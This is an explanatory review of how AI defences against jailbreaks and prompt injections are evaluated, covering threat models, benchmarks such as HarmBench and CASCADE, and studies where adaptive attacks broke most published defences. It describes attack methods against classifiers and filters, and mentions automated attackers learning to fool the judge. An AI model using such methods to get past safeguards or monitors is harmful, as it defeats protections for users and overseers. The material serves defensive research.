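# Comparing the Robustness of AI Defences Under a Shared Threat Model

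## What is compared, and what has to be held equal

An AI defence is any measure meant to stop a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from giving harmful help or following instructions that an outsider has planted in the material it reads. Some of what these models can explain about chemistry, biology and computer security would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add defences before they release a model, and publish figures on how well those defences withstand attacks.

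Anyone choosing or regulating a model would like to compare these figures side by side, but seldom can. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, observed that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, in their own terms. That shows whether the model has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

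### Kinds of defence

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. This adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that it tends to refuse such requests. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the most common published defences. It adds little computation per answer, but the developer has to repeat it for every new model. Putting safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, takes less work.

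A safety classifier is a separate model that scores a text as harmful or harmless. It becomes a content filter when combined with a rule that blocks everything above some score. An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used one of each, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. But an output classifier scores the answer without the request, and some answers can be understood only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request while the model is still writing.

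Another kind of monitor uses the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

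In practice developers combine these defences. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes more layers around the model GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, classifiers, detection after the fact, and a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

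Some layers detect misuse without blocking any answers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation just after responding, partly to rank cases for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. A test that counts only harmful answers leaves out this detection, even though it may well lead to an attacker losing their account.

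### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. An agent is a model that can act, for instance by sending messages or running programs, so the user may lose private data or have files deleted.

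The term "prompt injection" is used in slightly different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, calls the planted kind "indirect" and also lists "direct" prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. A figure for one kind of attack is no guide to the other, even when both are reported as robustness.

### The parts of a threat model

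A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources, and of what counts as a successful attack. Security engineers write one before testing, because "robust" has no meaning until they specify the attacker.

The attacker's goal may be a single harmful answer or a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Testers define "most" differently. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the requests, while Sharma and colleagues require a majority. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for their final system, but they required answers to all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. One attack answered more than five of the eight, which would count as universal under a majority threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends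 Report* records universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested, a finding that also depends on the threshold used.

Access is what the attacker can see or change. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Full knowledge of the weights. The attacker can inspect the model's internal states and calculate which changes to an input would push the output in the desired direction.
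- Outputs with numerical scores. The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens, and so can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
- Final outputs only. The attacker receives the finished text or a block, as an ordinary customer does.

A defence that is strong at one level of access can be worthless at another. The UK AI Security Institute notes that when a developer publishes a model's weights, cheap techniques can remove trained refusals, the attacker can switch off any separate filter, and the developer can no longer patch vulnerabilities found later. Threat models also exclude some attacks. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot retrain the model or write the opening of its answer, so their results don't show how well a defence would work on a service that permits either.

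An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues follow the old security convention of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

The attacker's budget covers queries, computing power, money and working time. Testers choose their own units for it. FAR.AI counts dollars, the UK AI Security Institute counts hours of expert effort, and OpenAI counts attempts. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes.

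### From attacks to a percentage

To measure an attack success rate, a tester takes a set of harmful requests, runs an attack on each, and has a judge, either a person or a program, decide which answers count as successes. Cunningham and colleagues used language models that mark each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer does. A judge that accepted vaguer answers would have produced a higher rate from the same transcripts.

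Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is usually the share of requests for which the attacker got what they wanted, not the share of attacks that worked, and the attacker may have tried hundreds of times on one request. A public contest in November 2026 shows how much the denominator matters. The security firm behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, achieved at least one.

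A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a comparison also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The attacks are either fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack suite is chosen in advance and run unchanged on every defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the defence it faces. OpenAI used both on GPT-6 Astra. It ran a stored set of adversarial prompts, and it ran automated attackers that change their approach over several turns in response to the model's answers. Against the automated attackers, it counted the model as successful only if it stayed safe through every attempt in the budget.

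### Two developers, each at 2%

Suppose two developers each report an attack success rate of 2%. Developer A allowed one try per request and made only mild requests, of the sort a library would answer. Developer B allowed a hundred tries per request and asked for help with serious weapons.

If a request has a chance p of succeeding on any one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each of A's requests has a 2% chance per try, A's rate after a hundred tries is 87%. B's rate of 2% after a hundred tries corresponds to about 0.02% per try, or one in five thousand. Under these assumptions, a first attempt is about a hundred times less likely to get past B's defence than A's.

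The calculation assumes that all requests are equally likely to succeed. If 2 in every 100 of A's requests succeed every time and the other 98 never do, a hundred tries at each would still leave A at 2%. So A's rate at B's budget could be anywhere from 2% to 87%, and the published figure doesn't narrow that range.

Real results fall between these extremes. The news site VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's graphical interface without safeguards, had a success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt on every target had the same chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% after twenty attempts. Some targets must have been much harder than others, so no formula alone can convert a one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate.

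Extra tries can only raise a success rate, so judging by the number of tries alone, B is at least as strong as A. But the difference in requests could still reverse the order. A's filter may be designed to catch weapons questions and leave mild ones to the model. Its 2% would then come from requests the filter was never meant to stop, and A might do better than B on B's requests. It might also do very badly on them, since it was never tested on any. Published work does include such mild requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found some that no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would rule out, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

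### What must match

For two figures to show which defence is stronger, seven things have to be the same:

- The underlying model. A filter has less left to catch if the model behind it already refuses most requests. Cunningham and colleagues tested two filter systems on different Claude models and argued that this mattered little, because the classifier does most of the work. Nobody can say that of refusal training, which is part of the model. A comparison between rival companies therefore ranks whole products.
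- The requests, in subject and in severity. The UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much easier to develop outside biological misuse than within it.
- The attack, including the access it needs. A fixed suite can carry a bias of its own. OpenAI's stored prompts came from attackers instructed to beat earlier GPT models, so the company expected those models to score worse than GPT-6 Astra.
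- The budget, in skill as well as in tries. A hundred attempts by a program that learns from each failure are worth more than a hundred repetitions.
- The judge, which must also be equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook one Claude model's safe behaviour for harmful answers, an error that was rare with other models.
- The settings. In a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported, injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, with no safeguards running. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. OpenAI runs its own jailbreak tests without its production classifiers, so those scores describe one layer of several. The threshold at which a filter blocks is a setting too.
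- The date. Developers patch their systems, and their tests change as well. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have moved on.

Hardly any two published figures meet all seven conditions, and researchers disagree about which to insist on. Some think testers should run the same attacks on every defence, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the defences. Others think testers should tailor their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would. A third group would compare the money, time or queries that a successful attack requires. The most sceptical researchers think most published success rates measure different quantities and cannot be used to rank defences.

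## The case for running the same attacks on every defence

The most direct way to make two attack success rates comparable is to run the same fixed suite of attacks on both defences, with the same requests, budget and judge. If one filter lets through 5% of the requests and another 20%, the gap can't come from a more skilful attacker, because the attacks were the same. Tailored attacks don't rule out that explanation, since the person designing them may have had a better idea against one defence than against the other.

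Fixed suites are also cheap to run and easy to check. Anyone with the code can rerun the test, and a university group or a small company can afford to because the attacks already exist. A defence that appears next year can go through the same test and be compared with older ones.

### The precedent in image recognition

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "lorry". Someone who knows how it works can often make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences against this, but for years it was hard to tell which worked.

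The field settled on a simple threat model in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change every pixel, but only by a small amount. On CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures, each colour value may usually change by at most 8 steps on its 255-step scale. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the change to the picture. Changes this small don't alter the correct answer, so any new answer is a mistake. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it gets right under every permitted change.

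Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run attacks and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. That count may be too high but never too low, since a better attack might have caused more errors. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to the standard attack of the time, which alters a picture in repeated steps towards a wrong answer. The tester had to choose the step size, and a bad choice could make a weak classifier look strong.

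Their replacement, AutoAttack, requires no such choices. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures the classifier still gets right. The first two are versions of the step-by-step attack that adjust their own step size and use different measures of the classifier's error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth doesn't use the classifier's internal workings. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

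Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two classifiers, and more than ten points lower for 13. This is strong evidence for fixed suites, because a standard test with no tuning was harsher than the tests most inventors had run on their own defences. Croce and Hein nevertheless proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and expected stronger attacks to follow.

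Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They ran the test themselves instead of relying on each inventor's figures, and they excluded three kinds of classifier that the standard attacks would misjudge:

- Classifiers that don't respond at all to tiny changes, for instance because they round off the pixel values first. Most of AutoAttack works by calculating which small change would increase the error. Here the calculation gives zero, and the attack fails even if the classifier is weak.
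- Classifiers with a random element. The same picture can get different answers on different runs, which makes the attack's calculations noisy and complicates the very definition of robust accuracy.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before answering. Tracing the effect of a small change through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Specialists can design attacks for such classifiers, but Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that worked reliably across them. They accepted some bias in which defences appeared on the leaderboard so that readers could trust the scores.

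The leaderboard also flags a result as doubtful if the random search lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The random search has less information than the other three attacks, so it should find little that they missed. One classifier had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and a longer random search, run because of this suspicious pattern, lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack's fixed attacks had revealed about three quarters of the overstatement.

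*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind. It also notes that the leaderboard has no undefended classifiers, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy each defence gives up.

### Language has no pixel limit

That comparison depended largely on the limit on pixel changes, which gave everyone the same problem. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness within the limit necessary but not sufficient. Real attackers don't have to stay within the limit, but a classifier that fails under tiny changes isn't robust, so the test was still meaningful.

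Attacks on chatbots have no equivalent of the limit on how far an attacker may alter an image. The attacker doesn't have to stay close to a given text, because any text that produces the harmful answer will do. Counting changed characters wouldn't help, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage, where the output is harmful but the user already had it. Whether an answer is harmful is also partly a matter of opinion, which is rarely true of whether a picture shows a cat.

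This weakens the analogy with AutoAttack, which searched a closed region, because a list of jailbreaks is a sample from an open-ended region and nobody knows how representative it is. Text is also harder to search, since a word can't be changed slightly in the way a shade of grey can. In early 2025, people were still better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that researchers have lost a check they had with image models. An attacker with no limit on pixel changes can always succeed by replacing the whole image, so if a defence survived such an attack, the tester knew that something was wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models had no comparable limit, yet they often failed even against undefended models. A low success rate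 might therefore mean either a strong defence or a weak attack.

Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring one kind of harm at a time, such as explicit instructions to use slurs, where a simple search of the output shows whether the attack worked. Pooled scores mix robustness with policy, because some suites count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a failure even though some developers never trained their models to refuse it. They also suggest artificial targets, such as a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. These targets require no judge, and the tester knows in advance that a successful attack exists. The researchers also want shared leaderboards, more work on open models, and research access to fixed versions of commercial models, which otherwise change without notice.

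The paper discusses the main objection to its proposal, which is that results on a simplified task may not carry over to real use. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours were altered. In language models, putting a harmful request into the past tense was once enough to jailbreak most of the leading systems. People found this weakness, which automated attacks had missed. Deployed products also have filters and account monitoring, which a simplified task leaves out. The proposal is therefore more useful for studying attack methods than for choosing a defence. Testing a model that guards a key can show which search method works best, but it gives a buyer little evidence about whether a filter will stop questions about weapons.

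### How to build a suite

Test suites for language models have mostly kept realistic harmful requests and standardised the rest of the test, a pattern set by two suites from 2024. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attacks were strongest. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) was also meant to let other researchers rerun old attacks, which many papers had made impossible by withholding the prompts.

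Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 harmful requests for HarmBench, guided by the usage policies of four developers. They tried to remove any that many people might make for innocent reasons, and they wanted requests on which a model would be more useful than a search engine. In a small check, one of them could find answers online for half of the requests sampled from AdvBench, an older collection, but for none of those sampled from a HarmBench group that comes with background material. Chao and colleagues paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a filter that reacts to keywords will block both a request to plan a fake charity and its harmless pair, a question about businesses that have misused donations.

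The attacks then turn each request into one or more test prompts. HarmBench launched with 18 attacks, ranging from simply asking to methods that calculate a string of characters from the model's weights. Attackers and defenders may tune their methods on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410. JailbreakBench stores the finished prompts and the number of queries it took to find each one, so anyone can send the prompts again.

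The tester then fixes the settings of the target model, including its system prompt and the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. In HarmBench the model always picks the most likely next token, which removes one source of variation between runs.

Many early papers judged an attack's success by searching the model's answer for certain phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that with this method, the number of tokens the model was allowed to write could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different limits, so their figures weren't comparable even where everything else matched. HarmBench sets the limit at 512 tokens.

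The last component is the judge. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it failed, for example by writing a program that doesn't run. Otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. To choose a judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates with the majority view of three experts on 300 examples. A phrase-matching program agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3 70B, with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Using one judge throughout applies the same rule to every defence, although the judge's errors may still affect some defences more than others.

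HarmBench's first results showed the value of this standardisation. Mazeika and colleagues ran the 18 attacks on 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. A comparison based on a single attack could therefore have made almost any model look robust. They also found no link between size and robustness within six model families, contrary to earlier work. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

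JailbreakBench, however, standardises the defences and leaves the attacks open, so it isn't strictly a fixed suite. Chao and colleagues expected different defences to require different attacks. They wrote that testing a defended model with prompts that worked on an undefended one gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Keeping the attacks current

An attack suite goes out of date quickly because new attacks appear every month and developers train their models against the old ones. Adding an attack used to require an engineer to read the paper, write the code and check it against the published results.

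*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) uses language models to implement attacks from published papers. One model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing. The system then runs the attack under the original paper's conditions. It took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack.

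Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this understates the mismatch because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Individual attacks typically differed from the published rate by 5.7 points, and ranged from 16 points below it to 20 above. The system also made a second attempt only when an attack fell more than ten points short, which pushes the average up.

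Reproduced success rates depend heavily on details that papers leave out. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and its original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, adding the code raised the rate by 48.6 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Paper2Skill*, using a different conversion method. Their average across six attacks was 72.65%, close to the published 72.86%, but results for single attacks ranged from 34 points below the published figure to 37.5 points above it.

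These gaps do limited damage to a comparison of defences, because a rebuilt attack that is weaker than the original is weaker against every defence, and all of them still face the same test. But a poor copy may miss a flaw that the original would have exposed, and if only one defence has that flaw, the comparison will make that defence look stronger than it is.

With the attacks rebuilt, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and one worked 94% of the time. The average against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was 9.1%, and half the attacks never worked, yet one succeeded on 82% of requests. A shared test doesn't settle how to summarise these results. The open model is about three times as robust by average success rate, but the two models differ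 little on the most successful attack, which is the one a well-informed attacker would choose.

### CASCADE: fifteen defences under one set of rules

HarmBench and Jailbreak Foundry mainly compare whole models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares defences that a company can add to a model without retraining it. The 15 defences work at three stages: input guards filter the request, input modifiers add or change text before the model sees it, and output guards filter the answer. Luo and Han tested them against 19 published attacks, using about 2,200 hours of GPU time.

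Testing every combination would have cost far too much, so they narrowed the field in four steps:

1. They sorted the attacks into five groups and ran them on six undefended models, using JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. They kept the strongest from each group, but dropped the group that asks the model to play a character, because newer models resisted it better than they resisted plain requests. Five attacks remained.
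2. They measured how much each defence, alone and together with others at the same stage, reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests. They kept the four best-performing options among single defences, among pairs, and so on.
3. They ran the five attacks on the surviving defences. For this they used two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, on which attacks often succeed, so that differences between defences would show.
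4. They combined the best defences from different stages and measured quality and attack success again.

Five fairness rules governed these steps:

- All attackers have the same abilities. They send one message, see only the text that comes back and can't change the system prompt. Published attacks differ on this point, and some assume control of the system prompt, which customers of real products rarely have.
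- All attacks within a group get the same number of queries. Queries cost money and repeated attempts risk detection, so an attack that needs more of them shouldn't get them free.
- Defences qualify by their rank on answer quality. Luo and Han considered a fixed cut-off, such as a 10% loss, but their quality score measures how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's, and no particular value of it marks the point where a loss becomes unacceptable.
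- An attack keeps its original number of queries when it faces a defence. A smaller budget would weaken the attack and make the defence look better than it is.
- The final choice takes account of security, answer quality and computing cost together, since a defence that does well on one often does badly on another.

Luo and Han's data show why the limit on queries matters. They sent the harmful requests to Vicuna with no attack and counted a request as successful if any try worked. The success rate was 58% with 5 tries, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. For Claude Sonnet 4 it rose only from 5% to 9%. On Vicuna, an attack with 80 tries would therefore have looked far better than one with 5, even if neither had any effect. The study can be used to rank defences, because each faced the same five attacks at the same budgets, but not to rank attacks from different groups, because budgets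 differ between groups, from 5 to 80 tries.

No single defence was best at everything. One input guard, a perplexity filter, blocks text that looks like gibberish. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of one attack, which adds a computed string of characters, from 93% to 1%, but a second attack still succeeded on every request. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, stopped the second attack completely but only reduced the first attack's success rate to 60%. Neither defence helped against an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. Defences are worth combining because their weaknesses differ in this way, and these differences would have been hard to see if separate studies had tested each defence against different attacks.

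Luo and Han recommend three combinations, depending on what the user values most:

| Priority | Defences | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder added to the request, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 seconds |
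| Low memory use | Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 seconds |

The results held up on newer models. On 200 HarmBench requests, the three combinations cut attack success by 90.4% to 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 84.8% to 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also rejected 1.2% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the models rejected without them. The average reductions in attack success can be misleading because they count each attack equally, however often it worked at first. On GPT-5.4-mini without added defences, three of the five attacks succeeded on less than 8% of requests. Stopping a handful of successes from one of these attacks improves the average as much as stopping more than a hundred from a more successful attack.

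The choice of attacks can also change how the defences rank. The perplexity filter scored 19.2% on its own, just ahead of the safety reminder at 18.1%. Almost all of the filter's score comes from the one attack it blocks. Without that attack, the filter would score about zero and the reminder about 6%, reversing their order. The stronger guards have wider leads, but readers should check which attacks a ranking depends on before trusting small differences.

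Luo and Han avoided the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks rarely worked on them in trial runs, which left too little for an added defence to improve. They acknowledge that by using undefended models to select attacks, they may have missed some that would defeat a particular defence. They decided against selecting attacks separately for each defence because critics could accuse them of choosing attacks to suit the result.

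## The case for attacking each defence in its own way

Many security researchers object that real attackers don't treat every defence alike. Someone who wants to get past a particular filter will study it, look for its weak point and drop whatever doesn't work. On this view, a robust defence is one that holds up against the best attack anyone could make, and a good score against a list of older attacks is weak evidence of that.

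In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal. One working attack proves that a defence is broken, but proving it robust would mean ruling out every attack, which no number of trials can do. The best result a defence can get is that people tried hard to break it and failed.

Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker searches for the inputs that fail. A fixed attack suite can miss failures too. Its inventors tuned the attacks on the defences that existed at the time, so the attacks may do badly against a new defence only because nobody has adjusted them to it.

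*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that, for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a filter that blocked exactly the prompts on a published jailbreak list would get a perfect score against that list, but an attacker could defeat it by changing a few words.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

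A tester who attacks a particular defence has to decide how much the attacker knows about it. The usual answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should do no harm if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret, because an army can change a key quickly but can't easily replace a system that all its units use.

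Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning. Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker can't see the model's weights. The defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions, but a single random value added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the real one. The design of a content filter would also be a poor secret, since replacing it means building another filter.

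Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about what to assume, so a developer can follow it without publishing anything. How much an attacker gains from knowing the design varies between defences.

### Three re-tests of image defences

Much of the support for tailored attacks comes from studies of image classifiers, in which researchers tried to break published defences, each within the limits its inventors had set.

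*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods of detecting doctored pictures. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

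One of the ten defences was a second neural network that sorted pictures into natural and doctored. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate against an attacker who ignored it. Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function, with "doctored" as an extra class, and searched for pictures that this function would put in the class they wanted. The search always succeeded, and the changes to the pictures were only about 10% larger than without the detector.

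*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven stopped the standard attacks only by disrupting the calculation of gradients, which those attacks rely on. By estimating the gradients in better ways, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these defences completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded every picture at random. Its inventors had claimed that an attack accounting for many of the random variations was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample of the variations, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

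Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove what the inventors of the other two defences had claimed. Both defences used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier to label doctored pictures correctly. The claims were modest, though. One classifier got 47% of pictures right under attack, and the other about 15%. Tailored attacks don't break every defence, so surviving them is some evidence that a defence is robust.

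According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no researchers ran adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet when the same team re-tested thirteen recent defences, it defeated every one using only well-known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for a different defence.

Tramèr and colleagues usually used simpler attacks than the defences' inventors had. One defence accepted a picture only if it passed two checks. Random noise had to leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and a small deliberate change had to be enough to alter it. The inventors had tested this defence with an attack that combined four mathematical objectives. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a picture that fooled the classifier with high confidence, then blended it with the original until the mixture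 passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero and the defence detected none of the attacks.

No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, had been run on four of them, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. It can't be run directly on defences that detect and reject images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could test defences comprehensively.

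These three studies re-tested 32 defences and at least partly defeated 30. That isn't an estimate of the failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas. But reviewers at leading conferences had accepted at least 22 of the 32, and the inventors of twelve of the last thirteen confirmed the results.

### Twelve defences for language models

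Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026. They thought testing had become worse since the work on images. Most developers of defences either reused old jailbreaks and prompt injections or ran general-purpose attacks without adapting them to the defence being tested.

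The study covered twelve defences in four families:

- Prompting defences add something to the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a defensive passage computed in advance.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Filtering defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate classifier to detect injections.
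- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material it read probably caused that action.

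Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first calculated changes to the prompt from the model's weights. The second was a language model that learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. The third was a search program in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the defence.

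The table compares the results with success rates under fixed or earlier attacks, where the study reports them. AgentDojo is a set of simulated agent tasks with ready-made prompt injections.

| Family | Defence | Test | Fixed or earlier attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | above 95% |
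| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | not given | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | not given | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Making the model print a set phrase | not given | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | above 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | above 90% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | above 90% |
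| Filtering | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Making the model do a different task | near 0% | above 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. MELON used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and MetaSecAlign is itself a model. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence.

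The search program succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and the two prompting defences tested on AgentDojo gave almost no protection. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed suite to 96% with attacks tailored to the defence, which shows that a fixed suite can greatly overstate robustness. PIGuard did better than the other filters but still failed in most cases. The search had some help against the filters because it received each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary customer might never see.

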